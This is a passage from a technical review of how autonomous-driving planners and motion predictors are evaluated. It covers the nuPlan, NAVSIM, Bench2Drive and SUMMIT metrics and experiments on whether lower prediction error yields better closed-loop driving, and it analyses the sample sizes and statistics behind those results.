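The ego vehicle follows the same path in the reactive test, so it loses the other 14 points only because the traffic has changed. An IDM vehicle may slow down where the real driver kept going, and the ego vehicle, which can't react, drives into it. A real person would have adapted, so the score of 80 reflects how far IDM traffic departs from real traffic, not human skill. A learned planner that copied the human perfectly would lose the same 14 points.

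Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM vehicles with learned ones and ran the test again on a different set of nuPlan scenarios. The score for repeating the human's drive rose from 75.86 to 94.25. This suggests that the IDM vehicles were the main reason for the lower score, although the new version also replays the vehicles that interact least with the ego vehicle, which makes the traffic more like the recording.

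### Bench2Drive and SUMMIT

CARLA, the simulator in which Villaflor and colleagues tested merging, generates its own towns and camera images. It can therefore test end-to-end systems, which need new images whenever the car moves. But its images and traffic don't come from real roads.

Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short CARLA routes, each with one of 44 kinds of difficult situation. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction and averaged over the routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists penalties of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. On nuPlan, the same collision would give the car a score of 0 if it were at fault.

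Researchers use two versions of this score. The first multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly, so two such penalties (0.49) lower it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. The second reports slow driving separately and allows more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

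*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that the routes are only about 150 metres long, so they barely test long-term planning, and that the models have already seen the towns in training. A rule-based expert with direct access to the simulator's data scores 97.02, which leaves little room for higher scores.

SUMMIT, an extension of CARLA, simulates dense, disorderly traffic on real street layouts, with cars, motorcycles and pedestrians that react to one another. Tran and colleagues used it to compare predictors and scored each drive for safety, efficiency and comfort.

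They also varied how fast the simulation runs relative to the predictor, so a slow forecast could reach the planner late. nuPlan instead pauses the simulated world while the planner computes. The slowest branching planner in the merging test described earlier needed 233 milliseconds per plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 3 metres. That delay has no effect in a paused simulation, which favours large predictors and planners with many branches.

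### NAVSIM: simulating a single plan

NAVSIM lies between an open-loop and a closed-loop test. The planner sees real sensor data from one moment and outputs a four-second trajectory. A controller follows it at ten steps a second while the other agents replay their recorded paths, and the planner never gets to revise it. Since the planner needs no images from positions the recording car never visited, NAVSIM avoids synthetic images while still checking whether the plan leads to a crash. For each scene, it computes

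PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 if it has one with a static object, and 0 if it has one with another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a safe time to collision, and C is comfort.

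| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| No violations, 80% progress | (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917 |
| Same, but too short a time to collision | (4 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.5 |
| Same as the first, but hits a static object | 0.5 × 0.917 = 0.458 |
| At-fault collision with a vehicle | 0 |

*S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages. If a car drives perfectly in one scene but hits a vehicle and leaves the road in another, its average score is 0.5, whereas multiplying the average NC by the average DAC would give 0.25.

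The choice of scenes strongly affects the scores, because unfiltered recordings consist mostly of situations in which nearly any planner does well. On such recordings, a car that just keeps its speed and heading scores 79%, against 91% for the human driver. The NAVSIM team removed scenes in which this trivial method scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. On the remaining scenes, the trivial method scored 22% and the human 95%.

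In a test with 151 planners, NAVSIM's score agreed better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than displacement errors did. But it can't measure how well a planner reacts or whether its errors build up over time. A contingency planner also loses its main advantage, because it has to commit to one trajectory before an oncoming car shows whether it will turn.

The second version of NAVSIM partly addresses the build-up of errors. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes it as also testing the planner on synthetic follow-up scenes, with more weight on those closer to where the planner's first plan ended. The total is the first score multiplied by the weighted average of the follow-up scores. For example, a first score of 0.9 and follow-up scores of 1.0 and 0.4, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, give 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74. This version also adds traffic lights and driving direction as multipliers, and it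 ignores violations that the human driver also committed.

### Learned traffic and its realism

A trained model can drive the other vehicles instead of replay or fixed rules. Hagedorn and colleagues put SMART, the motion-token model, into nuPlan and retested 14 planners. They concluded that IDM traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias the rankings. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports results in all three kinds of traffic.

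Peng and colleagues use a diffusion model. They measured how closely each kind of traffic resembled the recordings on a set of hard nuPlan scenarios, with Diffusion Planner driving the ego vehicle.

| Traffic | Gap from recorded times to collision | Variety of paths | Vehicles leaving the road | Collisions with ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | – | 0.988 | 4.36% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 0.0615 | 0.841 | 0% | 2.33% |
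| Learned | 0.0149 | 0.987 | 4.79% | 1.45% |

IDM vehicles never leave the road, but some vehicles in the recordings do, at least according to the map. IDM traffic is less varied, and if nearly every vehicle follows the centre of its lane, a test is unlikely to show the benefit of a model that predicts several distinct futures.

The usual measure of realism is the score from Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, which the earlier comparisons of encoders and output forms used. A model simulates each scene 32 times, and the score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is among those simulations. If the recorded car's speed at some moment falls in the same narrow range as 8 of the 32 simulated speeds, its estimated probability is 0.25. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a combination of such estimates for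 motion (speed and acceleration), interaction (collisions and time to collision) and use of the map (leaving the road). Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because real drivers vary and one recording can't match every simulation.

Small differences in this score can accompany large differences in behaviour. When that team adapted a driving model from Boston to Singapore, its realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765, while the share of drives that reached their goal rose from 42% to over 90%. However, the training directly rewarded reaching the goal, so the two figures may not necessarily rise together in other models.

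A high realism score also doesn't guarantee a good test for a planner. The recordings show how people respond to human-driven cars, but they contain little evidence of how people would respond to an ego vehicle that brakes for a turn that never happens. A traffic model trained on them must extrapolate in such cases.

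## Testing whether a more accurate predictor drives better

The most direct test is to keep the planner and scenes the same, swap the predictor, and see how well the car drives. If lower prediction error leads to better driving, ranking the predictors by error and by driving score should give roughly the same order. In experiments so far, it often doesn't, and researchers disagree about why.

### Errors on recordings and errors while driving

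Tran and colleagues ran eight predictors in SUMMIT's dense, reactive traffic. Two extend an agent's current velocity or acceleration, two copy the most similar past trajectories, and two are recurrent neural networks (LSTMs). The two most elaborate are LaneGCN, a graph neural network, and HiVT, a Transformer. They trained the learned models on data from SUMMIT, so a change of city or sensors between training and testing can't explain the results.

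The team paired each predictor with two planners. RVO plans a short time ahead and avoids the other agents' predicted paths, which it treats as certain. DESPOT samples many possible futures and searches for the actions that work best across them. Both planners controlled only the ego vehicle's speed, while a separate controller steered along a fixed 50-metre path. Each experiment tested every predictor in 50 scenarios. The driving score averages speed, jerk, and the share of time steps spent within 1 metre of another agent, after rescaling each to between 0 and 1. The team counted near misses rather than collisions because DESPOT rarely hit anything.

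Average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data did not correlate significantly with driving performance. With the DESPOT planner, predictors with larger errors tended to produce better driving, though this could be due to chance. With the RVO planner, scoring only the best of six predicted trajectories made the correlation stronger, but it was still not significant.

The team then measured the error during the drives, by comparing each forecast with what the agents did while the ego vehicle was acting on it. This "dynamic" ADE tracked driving much better with both planners. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the dynamics gap, which arises because recordings leave out how other drivers respond to the ego vehicle. They define it by treating the forecast a as an action that moves the whole scene from state s to state s′:

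T(s′ | s, a) = T₁(s′_ego | s, a) × T₂(s′_others | s)

The forecast affects only the first factor, the ego vehicle's next move, and a recording fixes that factor in advance.

The team compared this gap with other possible causes by measuring how far each one shifted the correlation towards the expected pattern, in which lower prediction error goes with better driving.

| Factor taken into account | RVO | DESPOT |
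|---|---|---|
| Agents with missing observations | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Only agents that may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Several predicted trajectories | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Dynamics gap | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Total disparity | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the disparity with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. The four factors overlap, so these percentages can't be read as shares of a whole. By the same arithmetic, predicting several trajectories accounts for another 70% with RVO, and the four factors add up to 1.42 with RVO and 1.97 with DESPOT, well above the total disparities. The table supports calling the dynamics gap the largest of the four factors, but not assigning each a separate share.

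The totals make sense as distances from a perfect correlation of −1. If so, the correlation between prediction error and driving performance was 0 with RVO and +0.65 with DESPOT, and measuring the error during the drives changed these to −0.77 and −0.51. With only eight predictors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the DESPOT result would still be uncertain.

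Dynamic error could be a result of bad driving as well as a cause of it, because an ego vehicle that brakes erratically makes the drivers around it harder to predict. Measuring dynamic error also requires running the simulation, which already gives the driving score.

### Accuracy against run time

In the runs above, the simulator paused until the predictor finished. Tran and colleagues also ran DESPOT with time limits. At 30 Hz, the simulation runs in real time and allows about 33 milliseconds per step. At 3 Hz and 1 Hz, it runs ten and thirty times slower. DESPOT needs many forecasts per decision, so the predictor's speed matters a lot. In 33 milliseconds, HiVT can make one forecast and the constant-velocity predictor can make about 30, not counting the planner's own computing time.

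| Predictor | Time per forecast | 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

At 30 Hz, constant velocity beat HiVT by 0.137. At 1 Hz the difference was 0.008, which could easily be chance over 50 scenarios. Run time therefore explains nearly all of HiVT's disadvantage in real time, but not why HiVT still had no lead at 1 Hz, when each step allowed enough time for about 40 forecasts.

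RVO's results were the same at every speed because it calls the predictor only once per step. A 24-millisecond predictor would not hurt such a planner's performance the way it hurts DESPOT's.

### Transformer predictors in replayed traffic

Bouzidi and colleagues tested more recent predictors in nuPlan, using replayed traffic so that the other agents behaved identically with every predictor. They picked 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the ego vehicle and another agent were at some moment on course to reach the same point within 3 seconds of each other.

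The predictors were MTR, Wayformer and AutoBots, a "Mini" version of each, a kinematic baseline and an oracle given the recorded futures. One form of the baseline predicts a single constant-velocity path, and the other predicts six paths with varied turning and acceleration. The errors in the table below are minFDE. The "change" column gives the distance between two consecutive forecasts for the same future moment, divided by the agent's speed.

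| Predictor | Error on training datasets | Error while driving | Change between updates | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 1.31 m | 2.20 m | 2.61 | 60 ms |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 m | 2.31 m | 2.82 | 37 ms |
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 1.95 m | 3.18 | 21 ms |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.15 m | 1.99 m | 2.70 | 20 ms |
| AutoBots | 1.27 m | 2.47 m | 5.46 | 21 ms |
| AutoBots-Mini | 3.20 m | 2.59 m | 6.13 | 19 ms |
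| Kinematic, one path | 5.37 m | 8.22 m | 1.08 | 0.3 ms |
| Kinematic, six paths | 2.60 m | 4.00 m | 1.04 | 1 ms |

The team paired each predictor with the contouring-control planner that uses only the most likely mode and with the contingency planner that groups futures into corridors. Scores range from 0 to 1, and collisions are counted out of 50 runs.

| Predictor | One-mode score | One-mode collisions | Corridor score | Corridor collisions |
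|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.746 | 6 | 0.881 | 1 |
| MTR | 0.697 | 6 | 0.818 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.697 | 8 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.654 | 7 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.693 | 5 | 0.836 | 2 |
| AutoBots | 0.585 | 7 | 0.790 | 4 |
| AutoBots-Mini | 0.580 | 7 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Kinematic | 0.697 | 9 | 0.748 | 2 |

With the one-mode planner, the kinematic baseline tied for the best score apart from the oracle's, and Wayformer, the most accurate learned model, scored lower. With the corridor planner, the baseline scored worst, the learned predictors better and the oracle best, as their errors would suggest. Among the six learned predictors, however, small differences in accuracy had little relation to driving scores. AutoBots-Mini scored slightly higher than AutoBots, although its error on the training datasets was two and a half times as large. Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving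 quality with the corridor planner stayed about the same until the average prediction error during the simulation passed 1.3 metres.

Changing the planner mattered more than changing the predictor. Switching to the corridor planner raised every learned predictor's score by 0.12 to 0.23, whereas the best and worst of them differed by only 0.06 with that planner. Much of the improvement may come from the search for corridors rather than from contingency planning, which Bouzidi and colleagues credit. The oracle's score also rose, by 0.135, even though it supplies only one future and so gave the planner no alternatives to prepare for.

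### What 50 runs can show

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, and Bouzidi and colleagues report that it "consistently outperforms its larger counterpart" in closed-loop driving. Their evidence comes from the corridor planner, with which MTR-Mini scored 0.850 against MTR's 0.818 and had one collision against four. With the one-mode planner, both models scored 0.697, and MTR-Mini had more collisions, eight against six.

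That makes five collisions in 100 runs. If the predictor had no effect and the runs were independent, the probability of a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would be

p = 2 × [C(50,0) C(50,5) + C(50,1) C(50,4)] / C(100,5) ≈ 0.36,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A difference this large would appear more than a third of the time by luck alone.

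Both predictors drove the same 50 scenes, so the runs weren't independent, and a better test counts only the scenes in which exactly one of them crashed. If MTR-Mini's collision happened in a scene where MTR also crashed, then MTR alone crashed in three scenes, and p is 0.25. If it happened in a different scene, then MTR alone crashed in four scenes and MTR-Mini alone in one, and p is 0.375. Detecting a true difference between collision rates of 2% and 8% with 80% probability would take roughly 200 independent runs per predictor.

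The difference in score between the two models doesn't add much evidence. An at-fault collision sets a scene's score to 0, so three extra at-fault collisions can lower a 50-scene average by about 0.05, which is more than the 0.032 difference.

The full-size MTR has 56 million more parameters than the smaller model, but they brought no visible benefit in these scenes, and the smaller model took about 60% as long to run. With so few scenes, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

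### Perfect forecasts and no forecasts

Another approach is to give a planner perfect forecasts and see how much room for improvement there is. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, did this with five planners on the 1,118 scenarios of nuPlan's Val14 set. PDM-Closed normally assumes that other agents keep a constant velocity. The other four use learned forecasts: DTPP grows a tree of possible ego plans and predicts how others would respond to each, GameFormer predicts everyone's motion in rounds of mutual response, and DIPP refines an initial plan by optimisation. The fifth planner combines GameFormer with DIPP. These are the scores out of 100 in replayed traffic:

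| Planner | Usual forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 93.80 | 41.07 |
| DTPP | 64.54 | 53.65 | 51.09 |
| GameFormer | 34.99 | 33.92 | 30.24 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 79.83 | 81.04 | 58.14 |
| DIPP | 73.35 | 74.19 | 49.58 |

Removing the forecasts lowered every planner's score, by up to 52 points. Replacing them with perfect forecasts raised scores by about one point at most and lowered DTPP's by 11. In reactive traffic on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios with parked vehicles, jaywalkers and dense lane changes, perfect forecasts lowered DTPP's score from 37 to 25 and DIPP's from 21 to 13. In one Val14 scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when it was given the pedestrian's exact future path, but avoided the same pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecast.

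This may be partly because these planners learned to work with their own imperfect forecasts, so a perfect forecast is an unfamiliar input. The "no forecast" condition has a similar problem, because the team created it by setting all predicted positions to zero.

Distelzweig and colleagues blame the limited range of plans that the planners evaluate. PDM-Closed chooses from 15 variations on following its current lane. Giving it 60 variations of the same kind barely changed its interPlan score, from 41.9 to 43.0. A new version that also evaluated moving into other lanes scored 63.7 with 60 candidates, without better forecasts. A planner that never evaluates lane changes cannot use an accurate forecast that a gap will open in the next lane. On Val14, where following the lane is usually enough, the new version scored slightly lower than the original.

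### Whether steady forecasts help

The findings conflict most on temporal consistency, which is how little the forecasts change from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues compared forecasts made one frame apart and found only a weak link between consistency and how well the car drove with either planner. Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency mattered for the one-mode planner but less for the corridor planner. In one of their examples, the forecast kept switching between two behaviours, which made the car drive jerkily and prevented the planner from settling on a solution.

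Most of Bouzidi's evidence comes from the two AutoBots models, whose forecasts changed about twice as much as those of the other learned predictors and whose one-mode scores were by far the lowest. Without these two, the pattern is much weaker. MTR, its Mini version, Wayformer-Mini and the kinematic baseline all scored between 0.693 and 0.697, even though the baseline's forecasts changed less than half as much as those of any other model. Only Wayformer, the least steady of the remaining models, scored lower.

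The AutoBots models also assigned much lower likelihoods to the recorded paths than the other learned predictors. If two modes have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change in the scene can swap their order, and a planner that follows only the top mode must then change its plan. Poor probabilities and unsteady forecasts may therefore be the same problem, and two models aren't enough to separate them.

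The choice of planner could explain why the two findings differ. A planner that commits to one long predicted path is affected every time the prediction switches. RVO looks only a short way ahead, where successive forecasts differ less, while DESPOT samples many futures and the corridor planner allows for more than one. Tran's experiments therefore contained no planner of the kind that Bouzidi found to be sensitive. Neither team ran a direct test, which would take one predictor, randomly swap the order of its modes without changing the trajectories, and run it with all four planners.

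Measuring steadiness by the total change between consecutive forecasts is also questionable, because it favours predictors that fail to respond to a turn. Suppose the oncoming car at the junction starts to turn, and one predictor forecasts sideways positions of 0, 0, 10 and 10 metres in four consecutive updates, while another forecasts 0, 10, 0 and 10. The first corrects its forecast once, for a total change of 10 metres, and the second switches back and forth, for a total of 30. But a predictor that misses the turn and keeps forecasting 0 has a total change of 0, the best score of the three. This is presumably why constant-velocity prediction does so well on the measure.

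*Mode Collapse Happens* proposes a definition that avoids this problem. A forecast counts as inconsistent only if it switches which way two agents pass each other and then switches back, while a single switch is accepted as a correction. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* warns that unsteady forecasts can make a planner misread another driver's intentions, but one remedy it suggests, measuring the deviation from frame to frame, would again penalise useful corrections.

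### Searching for a better score

If distance errors don't track driving performance, a score based on what the ego vehicle could run into might. *Beelines* (Shridhar, Ma and colleagues, 2020), from Uber's self-driving division, proposed such a score. Over a large set of fixed manoeuvres, it checks whether the ego vehicle's way is blocked by a real object that no forecast would have made it stop for. Suppose the car could reach two equally likely positions, and one contains a pedestrian whom the predictor missed. The risk is then 0.5, and it drops to 0 if the forecast puts the pedestrian there.

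To test the score, the team deliberately shortened a predictor's trajectories and simulated 99 difficult scenes. Eighteen scenes ended unsafely, involving 27 pedestrians and cyclists. Four of the ten agents with the highest risk scores were among those 27, a much higher hit rate than distance error achieved. Among the pedestrians and cyclists, a person stepping into the street ranked 9th by risk but 120th by distance error, because walking along the pavement and stepping off it lead to nearby positions.

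The experiment shows that the score can find dangerous errors made by one predictor, but not that it ranks different predictors correctly. The test also used shortened trajectories, which produce the kind of missed obstacle the score was designed to catch. Shridhar and colleagues proposed a corresponding score for needless braking, but their simulations tested only the safety score.

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample of 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. They ran MTR, AutoBots and Wayformer with a single planner and correlated several scores with driving quality. They reversed the sign of the errors so that a useful score would have a positive correlation.

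| Score | MTR | AutoBots | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (sign reversed) | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Diversity | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

In the first row, larger errors go with higher driving scores. Each correlation is calculated across scenarios for one fixed predictor, so it mostly compares easy scenes with hard ones and doesn't show which predictor an engineer should choose. Speed could raise both the error and the driving score even if the forecast had no effect on the car. Misjudging a car's speed by 10% for five seconds produces an error of 10 metres at 20 metres per second, but only 1 metre at 2 metres per second. Fast scenes also count as more efficient, and they may involve less stopping and starting. In Da's results, scenes with larger errors did have higher efficiency and less jerk, while the correlation with collisions was close to zero.

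Diversity here is the average area over which a model's predictions spread. Its correlation changes sign between predictors, so it can't serve as a general guide either. ED-Eva, the score that Da and colleagues recommend, combines diversity and error:

ED-Eva = P_c × diversity − (1 − P_c) × ADE,

where P_c is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. The idea is to reward variety at a busy junction and accuracy on an empty road. ED-Eva is the only score with a positive correlation for all three predictors, but it accounts for just 3% to 7% of the variation in driving quality.

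Even ED-Eva's positive correlation with driving may have little to do with the forecasts. For MTR and Wayformer, both components of the score correlate negatively with driving, so the positive result must come from the weighting. The same forecast, with a diversity of 0.3 and an ADE of 1.5 metres, scores −1.32 when P_c is 0.1 and 0.12 when P_c is 0.9. Since raising P_c always raises the score, ED-Eva may largely be sorting scenes by the network's estimate of how critical they are.

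A third candidate is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which also takes the predicted spreads and probabilities into account. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested it with a planner that avoids the area each agent is likely to occupy. They compared Trajectron++, the CVAE from 2020, with a constant-velocity predictor and with HAICU, a version of Trajectron++ that can also use perception's uncertainty about what kind of road user each agent is. The driving scores come from nuPlan with reactive traffic, and all results below are for an eight-second horizon.

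| Predictor | minADE | NLL | Driving score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 1,720 | 0.72 (0.04) |
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 3.29 | 0.55 (0.06) |
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 1.95 | 0.79 (0.04) |

HAICU had the largest distance error and the best driving score. Shah and colleagues conclude that for planners of this type, the quality of the predicted distribution matters more than distance error. The comparison between HAICU and Trajectron++ supports this conclusion, but the constant-velocity result conflicts with it. Constant velocity drove better than Trajectron++ even though its NLL was hundreds of times worse.

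The planner's reference trajectory comes from a prediction of the ego vehicle's own motion, and in the constant-velocity version that prediction also assumes constant velocity. The planner made only 43% as much progress as the human driver with Trajectron++, compared with 77% with constant velocity. The low score with Trajectron++ might therefore be partly due to poor forecasts of the ego vehicle rather than of other cars.

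*From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) showed that scores that treat agents separately cannot capture everything a planner uses. Wang kept the trajectories and each side's probabilities from joint forecasts, but multiplied the probabilities as if the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic moved independently. Every per-agent score stayed the same.

On 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenarios, this changed the planner's choice in 3.0% of cases, or in 8.1% when the planner gave more weight to the modes that best matched the plan being considered. Wang could not tell whether the new choices were better or worse, because the differences in outcome were indistinguishable from zero. The test was open-loop, so other road users did not react to the plans.

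### Which explanations fit

The dynamics gap can't fully explain why more accurate prediction doesn't reliably improve driving, because it depends on other agents responding to the ego vehicle. In replayed traffic, where agents don't respond, Bouzidi's more accurate Transformers still didn't reliably lead to better driving, and perfect forecasts barely improved Distelzweig's planners. Reactive traffic may well widen the gap between prediction accuracy and driving performance, but no team has run the same predictors and planners in both kinds of traffic to measure by how much.

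The planner explains more of the pattern. Constant-velocity forecasts were nearly as good as perfect ones for PDM-Closed, which only considers following its lane. Bouzidi's kinematic baseline tied with MTR when the planner used one mode and fell behind only when the planner could use several. Accurate multi-modal forecasts seem to help only when the planner can consider several futures, though DESPOT does so and showed no clear benefit from HiVT.

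The result also depends on which predictors are compared. Bouzidi's learned models all had final errors between 1.95 and 2.59 metres while driving, and chance differences in 50 scenes could easily hide the effect of such a narrow range. The kinematic baseline and the oracle are much further apart in error, and with the corridor planner they rank as expected. Lower error can also accompany safer driving when the difference in error is small. *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024) reports that switching to a different kind of forecast in a planner's safety monitor reduced the ADE from 0.328 to 0.302 metres and the collision rate in replayed traffic from 3.4% to 2.9%. This compares only two kinds of forecast, so it doesn't establish a trend.

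Time limits account for most of HiVT's poor performance at 30 Hz but can't explain any of the nuPlan results, because nuPlan pauses while the software computes. In a real car that replans ten times a second, MTR's 60 milliseconds would use more than half of each cycle before planning began. MTR-Mini would leave the planner 23 milliseconds more, an advantage that Bouzidi's scores don't reflect.

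## Planners trained to forecast the human driver's path

In the experiments so far, a predictor forecast other road users' paths and a separate planner chose the ego vehicle's path. Ego-forecasting planners drop this division and follow their own prediction of what a human driver would do. Training a planner to make that prediction is called behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning.

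### How small errors compound

Recordings of human driving mostly show the situations that human drivers get into. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second with its heading off by 1 degree, it drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres per second. After three seconds it is half a metre from the centre of its lane and still pointing the wrong way. A human would have corrected the drift long before, so the training data has few examples of how to recover. The planner's next output is therefore likely to be worse, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings. An open-loop test doesn't detect this growing error, because it returns the car to the human's recorded path before every forecast.

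Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the planner chooses a different action from the human, averaged over the states the human visits. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then over T steps

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost, π is the planner and π\* is the human.

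*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why error can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. The argument assumes that the planner never recovers from its first mistake. That mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and ruins the remaining T − t + 1 steps. A longer drive has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps to lose afterwards.

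A nuPlan simulation has 150 steps. With a mistake in one step out of a thousand, the expected number of bad steps is:

| Assumption | 150 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake spoils only its own step | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The planner never recovers from its first mistake | 10.8 | 41.0 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 22.5 | 90 |

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the damage if the planner recovers at once, and nearly quadruples it if the planner never recovers.

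The figure of 22.5 is an upper bound, and a planner may drive much better than that. Some problems do reach quadratic growth, but a car that is slightly off-centre can often steer back. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound, uTε, where u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the human takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5, the same error rate gives at most 0.75 extra bad steps in 150. For this bound, however, ε must be the error rate in the states the planner itself reaches, which open-loop tests don't measure. Both bounds also treat each action as right or wrong. A steering angle is nearly always slightly off, so an engineer would have to choose a tolerance before measuring ε.

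Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. Their proof requires a logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert, and a single policy that is used at every time step and can represent the expert. Driving planners normally use one network for every time step, but human drivers aren't deterministic. The paper also shows that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when experts vary their actions, though it disappears if mistakes are recoverable in a sense close to the one above.

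### PDM-Open and PDM-Closed

Dauner and colleagues built two very simple planners for nuPlan, only one of which forecasts the human driver's path. That planner, PDM-Open, is a small neural network. Its inputs are the centreline of the route for the next 120 metres and the ego vehicle's positions, velocities and accelerations over the past two seconds. It outputs the ego vehicle's positions at half-second intervals over the next eight seconds. It receives no information about other road users, so it can't react to a car in front.

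PDM-Closed has no learned parts. In each planning cycle it goes through these steps:

1. It finds a sequence of lanes that follows the route and extracts their centreline.
2. It forecasts every other agent by assuming constant velocity.
3. It generates 15 candidate plans with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), using five target speeds from 20% to 100% of the speed limit and three sideways offsets of −1, 0 and 1 metre.
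4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate with the same kind of controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses.
5. It scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

The open-loop score below runs from 0 to 100 and depends on errors in position and heading over eight seconds. A scene scores 0 if the error is too large. The other learned planners are UrbanDriver, GC-PGP and PlanCNN.

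| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| UrbanDriver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM alone | 38 | 76 | 77 |

The planner that best forecast the human driver's path had the lowest closed-loop score in replayed traffic. Across the six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and that closed-loop score is −0.89. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between learned and rule-based planners, so the table alone doesn't prove that better forecasting makes a given planner drive worse.

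A change to a planner can raise its open-loop score while lowering its closed-loop score. When Dauner and colleagues cut the IDM planner's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score fell from 76 to 66 in replayed traffic and from 77 to 54 in reactive traffic. In a version of PDM-Open without the centreline, adding the ego vehicle's past motion to its current state raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score in replayed traffic from 50 to 34. One likely reason is that a human's recent motion helps predict what the human does next, whereas in simulation the recent motion contains the planner's own errors, which the network then continues.

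The team also combined the two planners into PDM-Hybrid, which starts with PDM-Closed's plan and uses a small network to shift the positions beyond the first two seconds closer to the path a human would drive. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed. The closed-loop scores stayed at 93 and 92, while the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. Correcting the first two seconds as well raised the open-loop score to 87 but cut the reactive score to 58. Distance error over eight seconds can therefore depend mostly on the part of the plan that the car replaces before reaching it.

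### Why simple rules do well on nuPlan

PDM-Closed never deliberately changes lanes and has no model of what other drivers want, yet in replayed traffic it scores almost as high as the recorded human drive. Most of these scenes must therefore require little more than following a lane at a sensible speed. A constant-velocity forecast is often good enough for that, especially when the planner updates it ten times a second. Removing the forecasts lowered the reactive score only from 92 to 86. The drop was much larger in the earlier experiment that set all predicted positions to zero.

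The planner also has advantages it wouldn't have on the road. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, and it tests its plans on a copy of nuPlan's control system. It relies on a detailed map and clean tracks of other agents. Dauner and colleagues add that on nuPlan, attempted lane changes often end in collisions, which favours a planner that doesn't attempt them. PDM-Closed did much worse on the harder interPlan scenes, where staying in lane is often not enough.

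None of this accounts for the learned planners' poor driving. They had access to the same map and tracks, and even the plain IDM planner, which doesn't score candidates, drove better than any of them.

### Ego status as a shortcut

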